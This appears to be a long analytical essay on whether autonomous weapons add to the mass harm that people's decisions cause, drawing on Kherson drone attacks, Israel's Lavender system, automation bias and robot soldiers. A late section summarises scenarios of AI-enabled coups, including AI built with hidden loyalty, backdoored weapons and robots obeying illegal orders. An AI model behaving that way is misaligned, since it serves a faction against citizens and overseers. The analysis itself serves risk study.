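| Skills from war zones | Unlikely, then still unlikely | Likely, then highly likely | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility |
| AI-assisted planning | Realistic possibility, then likely | Realistic possibility, then likely | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility |
| AI-assisted coordination | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility |

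These phrases come from a scale that British intelligence analysts use, on which a "realistic possibility" means a chance of roughly 40 to 50 percent. They describe how likely a term is to rise at all, so a highly likely increase in success rate could still be tiny.

The success rate of attacks by returning fighters gets the highest rating. Unlike people who have only read a manual, these fighters know how to use a weapon when the enemy is trying to stop them. Ukrainian investigators have looked into reports that people linked to Latin American cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly FPV drones. According to the paper, the growth in Mexican attacks came before those reports. Ukraine also reportedly sent about 150 FPV drones and 20 experienced operators to the Syrian rebel group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, though the group had been making drones since 2019 and the help seems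 to have made only a modest difference. In the cases so far, people passed on skills rather than AI.

Making attacks more severe is harder, because attackers with a plan still have to obtain materials, build the weapons and get them to the target unnoticed. Kempkey and colleagues point out that bomb-making manuals were freely available for decades without producing a surge of sophisticated attacks. They judge that AI agents, which can already do parts of laboratory work and hacking, are least developed at carrying out attacks in the physical world. Groups that depend on local people for recruits and money also have a reason not to kill indiscriminately, because they risk losing both.

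The Mexican data show how much the death toll depends on the severity of each attack. The Nebraska count gives about 44 attempts a year. If success means killing someone, which is not how a cartel would define it, about 12 percent of attempts succeed and each success kills nearly three people on average, or about 15 people a year in total. Doubling both the number of attempts and the success rate would raise the total to about 60. Even if all 44 attacks succeeded, each would have to kill about 23,000 people for the total to reach a million in a year.

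The drone attack in Homs killed 123 people, by the higher count. Killing a million people would take more than 8,000 attacks of that size, or about 22 a day for a year.

The worst drone attack so far may be a poor guide to the worst one possible. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, several times more than almost any earlier terrorist attack, and a forecast based on earlier attacks would have missed them. Someone will probably eventually break the record set in Homs or Kalogi, perhaps by a wide margin. But even an attack ten times deadlier than the current record would kill about 1,200 people, and a global catastrophe would require one thousands of times deadlier than anything armed groups have done with drones.

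### Why swarms may spread unevenly

Kempkey and colleagues see drone swarms as the most concrete way attacks could become more severe. If the coordination software that Ukrainian units use spread to armed groups by the same routes as piloting skills, a few people could direct a much larger attack. They call the consequences for severity "substantial", although the swarms seen in combat so far have been small.

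Zachary Kallenborn classes armed, fully autonomous drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction, but in *A Plague on the Horizon* (2024) he doubts that they will spread quickly or evenly. His first reason is that some governments may not want them. Some dislike killing at a distance. Germany, for instance, did not let its forces use armed drones until April 2022. Others may not trust a swarm to work. If one drone mistakes a school bus for a tank and attacks it, the rest may follow, and an enemy might trick the swarm into attacking its own side.

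Logistics would limit even a government that wanted a large swarm. An army with a working swarm of 10,000 drones has to get it to the battlefield and replace the losses. At one stage of the war, Ukraine was losing an estimated 10,000 drones a month. A government also has to build the swarm or find a willing seller. When Kallenborn was writing, he credited only Israel with using a swarm in combat, so a buyer who wanted a proven system had one possible seller.

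Some of these obstacles are smaller than they seem. Engineering students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed Perdix, a swarm of 103 small drones that the Pentagon launched from fighter jets. An army that already has armed drones may mainly need software, which fits on a thumb drive and would be hard to control through export rules.

Kallenborn was writing about states, and fewer of the obstacles on his list would hinder a group planning a massacre. Such a group would have no scruples about killing from a distance, and if its victims were unarmed civilians, neither mistaken targets nor countermeasures would trouble it much. Production and delivery would still be obstacles, and a group without a state is much less able to overcome them than almost any government.

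### Groups without a state behind them

Judging by this record, a group without state backing could kill dozens of people in one drone attack, and perhaps a few hundred with luck and a large crowd. It could do so repeatedly, as the cartels have, if it controlled territory that the police could not enter. Preventing such attacks is a sensible use of police time and money. The danger is about as large as that from the bombs and rifles such groups already have.

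A group that grew much larger would lose its main advantage, surprise. Aguirre estimates that killing a million people would take two million drones, about 17,000 times as many as the SBU used. A group could hardly make or buy that many unnoticed. If it attacked in stages instead, it would lose surprise after the first attack, as the SBU did once Russia had moved its bombers.

A state sponsor could solve the supply problem. Iran has helped Hezbollah, Hamas and Yemen's Houthis acquire drones. But sponsors have their own interests, including avoiding retaliation, and they have usually supplied enough to harass an enemy rather than destroy a population. A state that handed over two million armed drones would in practice be carrying out the attack itself.

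Autonomy would reduce the number of pilots a small team or armed group needs and make its drones harder to stop, but it would not help a group with a hundred drones get a million.

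## Mass harm with humans making the decisions: Kherson and Gaza

Russia has the drones and pilots that small armed groups lack. Since July 2024, its crews have used drones to hunt civilians in and around the southern Ukrainian city of Kherson, and a person watching a screen chooses each victim. In Gaza, Israeli officers reportedly spent seconds approving each bombing target from a list that software had drawn up. Neither campaign needed an autonomous weapon, so they are the best evidence that the danger comes from people's decisions.

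### Drone attacks on civilians in Kherson

Ukraine retook Kherson in November 2022, and the Russian army withdrew to the opposite bank of the Dnipro River. *They are hunting us* (2025), a report by the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, found that Russian drone crews on that bank had systematically attacked civilians along more than 100 kilometres of the river since July 2024. The drones struck ambulances and people who were cycling, walking a dog, waiting for a bus or repairing a roof. Ukrainian prosecutors counted 146 dead and 1,405 injured in two districts between June 2024 and 10 March 2025.

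The commission's second account, the *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (2025), came out that October and covered a stretch of more than 300 kilometres. By then, local officials put the toll since July 2024 at over 200 dead and 2,000 injured. Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that drones caused 70 percent of the civilian casualties that UN monitors recorded in Kherson in January 2025, and that ambulance crews stopped going to some areas.

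Intent is usually hard to prove in war, because an attacker can say that a shell went astray or that the victim looked like a soldier. These defences are weak here, because every type of drone involved streamed live video to its pilot. Telegram channels linked to the Russian units posted hundreds of the recordings, some with background music. The commission worked out where 124 videos were filmed, interviewed 91 people and matched some of the victims to the footage.

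The people in the videos are visibly civilians, and most of the attacks took place in daylight. In January 2025 a 33-year-old man in Kherson noticed a drone behind him and hid under a tree. The drone stopped above the tree and dropped an explosive that badly injured his leg. A Telegram channel posted the video. Another post warned that "any movement is a target" inside the "red zone", an area the channels marked on maps.

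In May 2025 the commission concluded that Russian forces had committed the crime against humanity of murder and the war crime of intentionally attacking civilians. It judged that the attacks were meant mainly to spread terror. In October it added the crime against humanity of forcible transfer, because the attacks had driven thousands of people from their homes under a coordinated policy. These are investigators' findings rather than court verdicts.

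The pattern is hard to explain as the work of a few vicious crews. The units all belong to one formation, the "Dnepr" Group of Forces, whose commander told Russia's defence minister in July 2025 about a control system for using drones "according to a unified plan". The Conflict Intelligence Team, a group of researchers who track the war through public sources, notes that Kherson's civilian casualties kept rising in 2025 even though Russia replaced many of the units there. If the new crews kept attacking civilians as the old ones had, their superiors probably approved.

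Russia does not recognise the commission and left 35 written requests unanswered. It has repeatedly denied targeting civilians, according to the Saudi Gazette (2025). It also accuses Ukraine of drone attacks on civilians in occupied territory. The commission investigated these accusations but could not reach a conclusion without access to the area or answers from Russia, so its reports do not clear Ukraine.

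Civilian deaths from drones have also risen along the rest of the front. Short-range drones killed 226 civilians in frontline areas in 2024 and 580 in 2025, according to figures on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service. UN News' *'Hunted' by drones* (2026) reports 89 deaths in June 2026, the highest monthly figure up to then.

### Hundreds of attacks for each death

In August 2024, the governor of Kherson region said Russia had attacked the region with drones about 3,300 times in 30 days, killing seven people and injuring 112. That is about 470 attacks for each death, and 28 for each person killed or injured.

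More recent figures give a similar result. The governor now reports up to 6,500 drone strikes a week, according to *Russia used everything but nuclear weapons against civilians in Ukraine’s Kherson Oblast* (Mukhina, 2026). At that rate, there would be about 28,000 strikes a month, or more than 300 per death even if all 89 civilians killed by short-range drones in June had died in Kherson.

These ratios are rough, because the governor's counts probably include attacks on soldiers, empty cars and buildings. Still, they imply far fewer deaths per drone than Anthony Aguirre's assumption of one death for every two drones, or even the pessimistic one of one for every hundred. They are also evidence against the idea that civilians are much easier to kill than soldiers. Kherson's residents have learned to stay indoors, listen for buzzing and go out on cloudy days.

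But the crews may not have been trying to kill as many people as possible. People posting on the Telegram channels kept telling residents to leave, and a death every few days is enough to frighten a city's population. A force that wanted a massacre would choose different targets and would probably kill more people per attack, though nobody knows how many more.

Launching 6,500 strikes a week would take about 93 crews, or 370 people, if each crew has four people and makes ten launches a day. Mukhina reports that 140,000 residents remain in Kherson. A few hundred people can therefore make daily life in a city close to unbearable without any autonomous weapons, provided that an army supplies their drones and holds the other side of the river. This is a form of mass coercion, though not subjugation in the sense of lasting rule, since Russia does not govern the city.

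### What Israeli officers said about Lavender

Lavender is a program that rates people but does not fire weapons. Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said the program scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 according to how many characteristics each person shared with known militants. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

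Fortune (2024), which could not verify the claims, reports that the data used to develop the program included data on some civil defence workers. Software trained on such data can learn to treat a rescue worker's habits as signs of a militant.

According to the officers, a check of several hundred names found that Lavender was wrong about 10 percent of the time. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without having to examine why it had picked someone. One officer called the human role a "rubber stamp" and described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was male.

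If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. At an hour each, the same officer would need about 20 years. So a program that only makes lists can greatly reduce the number of people needed to choose targets, though the army still needs as many people to fly aircraft and load bombs.

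The officers also said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. This may matter more than the errors. Among ten such targets, a 10 percent error rate would put one wrong person on the list, while the limit, which was set by people rather than software, would permit 150 to 200 bystanders to die.

### The Israeli military's denial and the evidence since

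The IDF, Israel's military, denied much of this in a reply to the Guardian. It said it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives", and that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. It rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

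*Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) compared the two accounts and found that they overlap more than their tone suggests. The IDF described its rules, while the officers described what they did. An "independent examination" could last 20 seconds, and officers could treat a database as a list of approved targets even if nobody had designed it as one.

The denial that Lavender makes predictions is harder to believe. Abraham cites a 2023 lecture in which the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described a program that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes Lavender as assigning ratings. The NZ Herald later described it as a machine-learning tool that predicts how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group. Some officers in the intelligence division reportedly worried that the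 technology hid underlying flaws, because reports to senior leaders did not show how the army had obtained the intelligence.

It is therefore fairly well established that Lavender exists and scores people. The figures of 37,000 names, 10 percent and 20 seconds still depend on the accounts of a few anonymous officers. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that Israel has used AI more for speed than accuracy, but that outsiders cannot fully check the claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

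The war in Gaza had killed at least 64,656 Palestinians by about September 2025, including more than 18,000 children, according to UN figures quoted by the Lieber Institute at West Point. That total includes fighters and covers every kind of weapon, and nobody has published how many people died because Lavender marked them. The total is about 6 percent of the million-death threshold, in one small territory. Autonomous weapons have reportedly killed about five people in Libya and Ukraine.

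Israel's intentions are also more disputed than those of the Kherson pilots. A UN commission has concluded that Israel is committing genocide, which Israel denies. Gaza is good evidence that human decisions can cause enormous harm with AI in a supporting role, but it is less clear whether to call Israel's conduct misuse or a very permissive way of fighting.

### Automation bias

An attack is formally under human control if a person approves each target. But automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it, can weaken the protection this approval provides.

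Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured automation bias in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students in a simple flight simulator had to respond to events shown on gauges that were always correct. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, these students responded only 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students working without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students with the aid followed its advice about 65 percent of the time.

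So a person supervising a machine can do worse than a person working alone. The students were not soldiers, and nobody's life depended on their answers, which may have made them careless. But they had reliable gauges, while an officer with 20 seconds and no duty to look at Lavender's reasons would have had much less to go on. If officers also let through 65 percent of the program's mistakes, about 2,400 of the 3,700 people wrongly marked would have stayed on the list. Checking that the target was a man would not have helped most of the wrongly marked people, since most were probably men.

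Training may reduce the bias. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from people or machines. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew a lot. But training helps little when an officer has no time to check. A commander who wants more targets can shorten the checks and still have a human approve every target.

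### The same orders with autonomous drones

To see what autonomy would add, suppose the commanders opposite Kherson kept the same aims but replaced their pilots with software that attacked anyone it recognised as human.

The number of attacks would no longer depend on how many pilots they had. With pilots, the limit is:

attacks per day = the smaller of (drones available) and (pilots × flights per pilot)

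Autonomy would let an army fly more drones than it has pilots for, but it would not increase the supply of drones. At Kherson's current rate of about 930 attacks a day, 93 pilots are enough, so autonomy would add almost nothing unless the army had many more drones than it could fly. Flying 100,000 drones a day would take 10,000 pilots, so autonomy would matter a great deal. At the 2024 ratio of 470 attacks per death, killing a million people in a year would take about 129,000 crews, or half a million people. Software could replace many of them, but the army would still need enough drones for 470 million attacks, even if it reused some.

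Pilots can also refuse to attack civilians, but in Kherson the army needed only a few hundred willing people and evidently found them. Finding 10,000 people who would use an armed drone to chase a cyclist would be harder, though perhaps not for a large army that punishes refusal. Soldiers may be less willing to attack their compatriots, which is why their refusal has been a check on rulers.

Autonomous drones would be harder to jam, too, but fibre-optic cables offer the same advantage and leave the pilot in charge.

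The effect on evidence could be larger. The commission established intent largely from the video the pilots had watched. A drone that transmits nothing leaves no proof that anyone saw the victim, and its commander could blame a software error, which might be the real cause. Investigators would need to recover readable memory from the wreckage, as they reportedly did in Zaporizhzhia. An instruction to attack any human being would be better evidence of a policy than a video of one attack, but investigators might never find it.

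The attackers would also lose something by replacing pilots with simple software. The videos helped to spread fear, and a pilot can recognise an ambulance or a repair crew more reliably. A force that wants to terrorise particular people may therefore prefer to keep its pilots.

### The same weapons with different orders

The opposite test keeps the weapons the same and changes what people want to do with them. A temporary local ceasefire that began in October 2026 around Oleshky, across the river from Kherson, came close to such a test. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) recorded no civilian casualties from attacks in Kherson region while the ceasefire lasted. Euronews' *Russia resumes attacks on Ukraine's Kherson region after truce ends, Kyiv says* (2026) reports that the attacks then resumed.

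During the ceasefire, the drones were still on the riverbank and the pilots had the same training, so civilian casualties from attacks depended on the orders. This supports the view that intention matters most, although the evidence is limited because the ceasefire was short and other weapons also stopped firing.

The one exception was mines, which went on causing civilian casualties during the ceasefire. Since mines are simple autonomous weapons, this is the clearest case in Kherson of harm that comes from autonomy itself. Even when pilots obey a ceasefire, a mine stays dangerous until someone clears it or it stops working. Residents had told the commission that drones were dropping mines in their towns and on the roads between them, so the same campaign used both piloted and autonomous weapons.

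Whether newer weapons could go on killing after a truce depends on how long they stay active. A small attack drone runs out of power quickly, but an unattended sentry gun with a power supply could go on killing for months if nobody was able to switch it off. Autonomous weapons can also cause harm when nobody had bad intentions, as in an accident between nuclear powers.

### Could machines kill fewer civilians?

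Some people instead conclude from human atrocities that machines might behave better. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known version of this argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He argued that soldiers kill unlawfully because they are frightened, angry or grieving for friends, or because they see what they expect to see. A robot has no life to protect, so in his view it can hold its fire until it is clear that a person is hostile.

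Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and about 10 percent admitted mistreating them. As a remedy, Arkin proposes an "ethical governor", software that checks each attack a robot is about to make against the laws of war and blocks any that would break them. Robots could also record what nearby soldiers do, which might deter crimes.

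Kyle Bogosian made a similar argument in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* (2017), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He opposed the campaign for a ban, partly because he thought machines could be more accurate than soldiers and would not kill out of anger or revenge.

Kherson gives this argument some support. The pilot attacked the man under the tree, which a drone with a working ethical governor would not have done. Human decisions protected few people there, and anyone who considers them a safeguard in themselves has to explain why.

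But the commanders in Kherson would never have installed the governor, or would have switched it off. Arkin's proposal could help an army that wants to obey the law and has trouble controlling its soldiers. It would not stop an army whose policy is to attack civilians, and it may make matters worse if the research produces better target recognition that such an army can use without the governor.

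*Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, gives a different reply. It argues that emotions restrain soldiers as well as provoke them, and that understanding people often depends on emotion. In one example, a frightened mother runs towards her children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier might understand her fear and hold fire, while a robot in the same position might register a person charging at it and two others with weapons. Arkin accepts that the technology is not ready, and in 2013 he supported a moratorium until machines could meet the legal standard.

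Better accuracy could also lead to more deaths if it led to more attacks. If a machine halved the number of unlawful deaths per attack but made attacks so easy that an army carried out three times as many, unlawful deaths would rise by half. The officers' accounts suggest that the army used the time Lavender saved to approve more targets rather than to check each one more carefully.

Arkin and Bogosian could be right about some armies, but the benefit they describe depends on commanders who want to spare civilians. Commanders' intentions are therefore the most important factor even in the argument for autonomous weapons.

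### Misuse or autonomy

Removing every autonomous drone from the world would have saved hardly anyone in Kherson or Gaza. The misuse argument is clearly right about what has happened so far. It is weaker as a forecast, because both campaigns could be run with the people available. A government that wanted to kill a million people in a day with small drones would not have enough people to operate them, so it would have to make the drones autonomous.

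When killing is deliberate, autonomy mostly increases the harm from misuse rather than posing a separate risk. How much it adds depends on how short the attacker is of willing people. It would add little in Kherson, where a few hundred were enough, but much more for a ruler with a million drones and few loyal pilots. Mines and accidents are different because they can kill people whom nobody wanted to kill.

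The two campaigns also call for different remedies. Prosecuting commanders could deter attacks like those in Kherson, if anyone can arrest them. Lavender would need rules about how officers approve targets, including how long they must spend and what evidence they must see. A ban on autonomous weapons would not have covered either case, because the Kherson drones had pilots and Lavender is not a weapon.

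## Robot soldiers and the seizure of power

The Russian commanders opposite Kherson needed only a few hundred willing people. A ruler who wants to control a whole country by force needs far more, and may have to ask them to shoot their neighbours. In a country of 50 million, armed machines could in principle cut the number of people needed from about a million to about 60,000. But in late 2026 robots still can't do most of a soldier's or police officer's job, and rulers can usually find people who will do it for less money.

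### Leipzig, Moscow and Beijing

In autumn 1989, East Germany's Communist government threatened to use firearms to end the protests in Leipzig. On Monday 9 October, at least 70,000 people marched anyway. About 8,000 members of the security forces were waiting, according to *October 9, 1989*, a history page from the Runde Ecke museum in Leipzig. The police had live ammunition, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported two months later.

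Nobody fired on the marchers. The Leipzig police chief saw how many there were and suggested a retreat. The party's acting secretary in the city could not reach the country's leader, Erich Honecker, by phone, so he used his own authority to cancel the order to act, Runde Ecke Leipzig reports. Supporters of Egon Krenz, then the Politburo's security chief, later said that Krenz had prevented an attack. The conductor Kurt Masur, one of the local figures who had appealed for calm, replied that Krenz gave his instructions only after the march had begun, and Communist officials confirmed this.

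Officials made the decision to hold back, not the men with the guns, and the police chief seems to have weighed the odds as much as right and wrong. The marchers were protected because several people stood between Honecker and the trigger, and any of them could hesitate. If the 8,000 had been machines with orders to clear the ring road at six o'clock, they would have gone ahead when the phone went unanswered.

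The men who tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991 included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, who together formally commanded nearly every armed person in the country. They confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow, where crowds gathered to protect Boris Yeltsin in the Russian parliament building. The plotters wanted to storm the building, but officers in the KGB's special forces refused and army commanders also held back. Three protesters died, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

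A commander's refusal to use force does not always stop a crackdown. China's leaders declared martial law in Beijing on 20 May 1989, but residents blocked the roads and the first troops could not get through. Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his soldiers against the protesters, and a military court later sent him to prison. The leadership replaced him and brought in units from across the country. On the night of 3 June, soldiers shot their way to Tiananmen Square, killing hundreds of people and possibly thousands.

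Some in China also refused orders, but their refusals failed because the leadership had other units to turn to and two weeks to bring them in. Armed machines could let a ruler get around a refusal without that wait, since no single officer's refusal would matter much.

### How much soldiers' refusal matters

Three famous cases could easily be unrepresentative. Stephan and Chenoweth (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a regime, end an occupation or win secession. They recorded whether each campaign was mainly violent, whether it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending, and whether the security forces defected. They counted only large-scale failures to carry out orders as defection, not a few soldiers deserting.

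Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Security forces defected in about 52 percent of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 percent of the successful violent ones. Defections made a nonviolent campaign 46 times more likely to succeed.

That number compares odds rather than probabilities. If a campaign without defections has one chance of success for every two of failure, leaving partial successes aside, its probability of success is 33 percent. Multiplying the odds by 46 gives 23 to one, or a probability of 96 percent. The probability roughly triples, which is still a very large effect. The estimate comes from only 94 campaigns, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

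The bigger problem, which Stephan and Chenoweth accept, is that their data cannot establish causation because they did not record the order of events. Soldiers often abandon a government that is about to fall anyway. The data also leave out campaigns that the police crushed at the start, which probably inflates the success rates.

Chenoweth and Stephan's book *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) developed the argument and made it famous. According to a review in E-International Relations, the book found that defections raised the probability of success by 60 percent. That figure is now provisional, because Chenoweth's website has carried an erratum and 13 pages of corrected tables since April 2026. In the same month, *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein, 2026) reported that some of the book's results were wrong in ways that favoured civil resistance,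 and that its main finding did not hold under modest changes to the statistical model. Chenoweth and Stephan defended the evidence, calling it "surprisingly strong" in the title of an August working paper listed on Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page.

The dispute is mostly about whether peaceful campaigns do better than violent ones. The question raised by a robot army is instead whether a government can survive when its soldiers stop obeying. Nobody in the dispute seems to think such disobedience is harmless to rulers.

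Stephan and Chenoweth had expected peaceful protest to cause more defections than violence, but found no significant effect. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates think that earlier studies lumped too many behaviours together. In *Disaggregating Defection* (2025), they separated these behaviours and found that nonviolent campaigns made security forces more likely to shirk, to criticise the regime or to withdraw their support from it. Desertion and switching sides were more common when the campaign was violent.

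Soldiers can shirk an unlawful order in ways that are easy to overlook and hard to punish. A driver can report engine trouble, and a captain can ask for the order in writing. Robots also break down, but their breakdowns are no more likely when an order is unlawful.

Even so, about half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without large-scale defection by soldiers or police. Civil servants, businesses and workers can also bring down a government by withdrawing their cooperation, and armed robots would not replace them.

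### Three ways AI could help someone take power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, sets out the fullest argument that AI could end rulers' dependence on other people. They think a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. They consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies the most likely to do so.

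Their first concern is machines openly loyal to one leader. In one scenario, a country buys robots to replace its soldiers during a crisis with a rival. The head of state argues that a commander-in-chief's forces should obey him, and there is no time for a long debate. The manufacturer trains the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, and in some situations the robots obey an illegal order.

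Loyalty could also be hidden. A company executive might have AI systems build a secret allegiance into the next generation of AI, which would pass it on to its successors. Some of these systems would eventually design or control weapons. The army would test them, but they might behave perfectly until the day of the coup, and the company that built them might be the only organisation with enough expertise to find the problem.

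The remaining danger is that a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a takeover, hack into the army's machines or design new weapons. In the report's most extreme scenario, the head of a company with automated factories orders a robot workforce to build an army of tiny drones, and there are no employees left to warn anyone.

Davidson and colleagues explicitly assume AI that surpasses top human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers entirely. They wrote in April 2025 that all three dangers depended on AI much more advanced than anything then available. The report is therefore not evidence that narrow machines could do the same, and the three parts of its argument apply to such machines to very different degrees.

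### What would still work with narrow machines

Of the concerns about robot soldiers helping someone seize power, obedience is the one that best carries over to narrow machines. A narrow machine has no loyalties and works for whoever holds the access codes. Forethought worries about how an AI soldier would weigh the constitution against a president's order, but a gun that fires at human shapes after curfew can't make that judgment. It is less useful than a more intelligent robot, but more dependable for a ruler planning something illegal.

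Hidden loyalty is mostly not a risk with narrow weapons, because it requires a system that understands whose interests it serves and pursues them flexibly. The report distinguishes this from a backdoor, a hidden change that makes software misbehave in a few rare situations. Narrow weapons can have backdoors. One that switched off the guns of every unit outside the capital would be very helpful to a plotter, and inserting it might take only a few programmers.

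Exclusive access is still a danger with narrow AI, because someone could gain sole control of machines that other people had built for an ordinary army. A large drone stockpile poses the same danger. But nobody could use narrow software to invent new weapons in secret or to run factories without workers. Hacking is a possible way to gain control, since machines that run the same software may share the same flaw. If the hackers relied on a very capable AI model to find that flaw, the danger would no longer come from narrow AI alone.

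The report also predicts that strikes could become useless because AI workers would replace the strikers. Narrow machines can't replace them. A regime with a million armed robots would still need people to run its power stations, harvest its crops and pay its taxes, and it couldn't get the work done by shooting strikers.

Taking power can require far fewer people than keeping it. Forethought cites a coup by ten soldiers in Ghana in 1981 and another by 60 in Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. These coups worked because the rest of the army did not intervene. A plotter hardly needs robots to occupy a palace and a television station, but subjugating a population takes an armed presence in every town for years.

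### A garrison of a million machines

The usual estimate of that presence comes from James Quinlivan, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation. He looked at campaigns to control restive populations, such as the British ones in Malaya and Northern Ireland, and concluded that they required about 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. At that ratio, a country of 50 million would require a million soldiers and police.

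The ratio is a rule of thumb, and having enough security personnel does not guarantee that they will act. Leipzig had a little over half a million inhabitants in 1989, so the 8,000 members of the security forces waiting for the march amounted to about 15 per 1,000 inhabitants, not far below Quinlivan's ratio.

Now suppose that each machine could replace one soldier. The number of people the regime needs is then:

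people = machines ÷ machines per supervisor + machines ÷ machines per technician

If one person can supervise 100 machines and one technician can look after 20, a million machines need 10,000 supervisors and 50,000 technicians. Both ratios are assumptions, since nobody has run such a force. The table shows how the numbers change with different ratios.

| Machines per supervisor | Machines per technician | Supervisors | Technicians | People needed |
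|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 51,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 10,000 | 200,000 | 210,000 |
| 1 | 20 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 1,050,000 |

The bottom row describes robots that each need a remote operator, like most of the ground robots in Ukraine. With these, the regime would need just as many people as before. Autonomy therefore accounts for nearly all of the reduction in people, but only up to a point. Once one person can supervise 100 machines, maintenance becomes the limit. Making the software ten times better would then cut the number of people needed by only 9,000, while machines that break down more often could raise it by 150,000.

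The calculation assumes that a machine works the same hours as a soldier, about a quarter of the week. If machines ran around the clock, a quarter as many could do the job, but each supervisor's post would need about four people to cover it, and each machine would wear out about four times as fast. The number of people needed would stay roughly the same.

A ruler can select and reward 60,000 people much more carefully than a million, though 60,000 is still far more than a terrorist cell or a company board. Leaving aside the cost of the machines, a ruler who divided the wages of a million soldiers among the 60,000 could pay each of them more than 16 times as much. Few of them would ever face a crowd. A technician who changes batteries in a depot helps hold the country down without ever having to decide whether to shoot a student.

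### What robots can do in late 2026

One machine per soldier is the most generous assumption in the calculation. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose AI models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Google DeepMind did better with software made for robots. Its *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a trial in which a humanoid picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success.

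A success rate of 96 percent is impressive in a factory, where nobody is trying to stop the robot, but it would still keep a supervisor very busy. If 100 robots each attempted 50 tasks in an eight-hour shift, 4 percent of the 5,000 tasks would fail, or about one every two and a half minutes. At a success rate of 61 percent, a task would fail about every 15 seconds. Robots can recover from some mistakes by trying again, but having one person supervise 100 robots currently looks optimistic for any task that involves hands.

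The test with language models also makes it harder to say what counts as narrow AI. A model that can do mathematics, write software and steer a humanoid is not narrow. If robots need such a model to search a house or arrest someone, a robot police force would have to wait for general AI, or something close to it. The makers of such a model could also train it to refuse orders, which is impossible with a gun triggered by a motion sensor.

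Police have used robots for years, mostly as cameras and tools. In 2016 the Dallas police killed a gunman with an explosive carried by a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot. San Francisco's supervisors voted in 2022 to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed the decision about a week later after protests. New York's police tested a wheeled patrol robot, accompanied by officers, in the Times Square subway station in 2023 and retired it within months. People made every decision about force in these cases, and none of the robots did an officer's job. In Ukraine, armed ground robots have captured positions and taken prisoners, but they were remotely controlled and needed a large crew to support them.

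A ruler might make do with machines much less capable than a robot police officer. Keeping people off the streets takes only a camera, a weapon and a rule about who may be outside, and the software for that already exists. As in Kherson, fear would keep many people indoors.

Besides frightening people, Quinlivan's soldiers guarded bridges, searched houses, questioned suspects and learned who lived where. Current machines could take over some of the guarding and most of the shooting, so a mixed force of humans and robots is more plausible than an all-robot one. If machines took half of the million jobs, the regime would still need 500,000 people for the rest, plus 30,000 to run the machines.

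Even a saving that looks this modest could remove much of the protection that refusal gives, because machines would take the jobs that people are most likely to refuse. The remaining police officers could make arrests and check papers for their whole careers without anyone ordering them to fire on a crowd.

### Why a ruler might keep the soldiers

The simplest reason is that human soldiers are much cheaper than humanoid robots today in most countries where such a ruler might come to power. Forethought cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd that a humanoid costs about $18 an hour to run, including its purchase price, and that mass production could bring this below $1. At 40 hours a week, the current figure comes to about $37,000 a year, or $37 billion for a million robots. A soldier paid $500 a month for the same hours costs about $3 an hour. Soldiers can also already climb stairs and conduct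 interrogations. At $1 an hour, humanoids would be cheaper than these soldiers, although simple armed machines could become cheaper than soldiers sooner.

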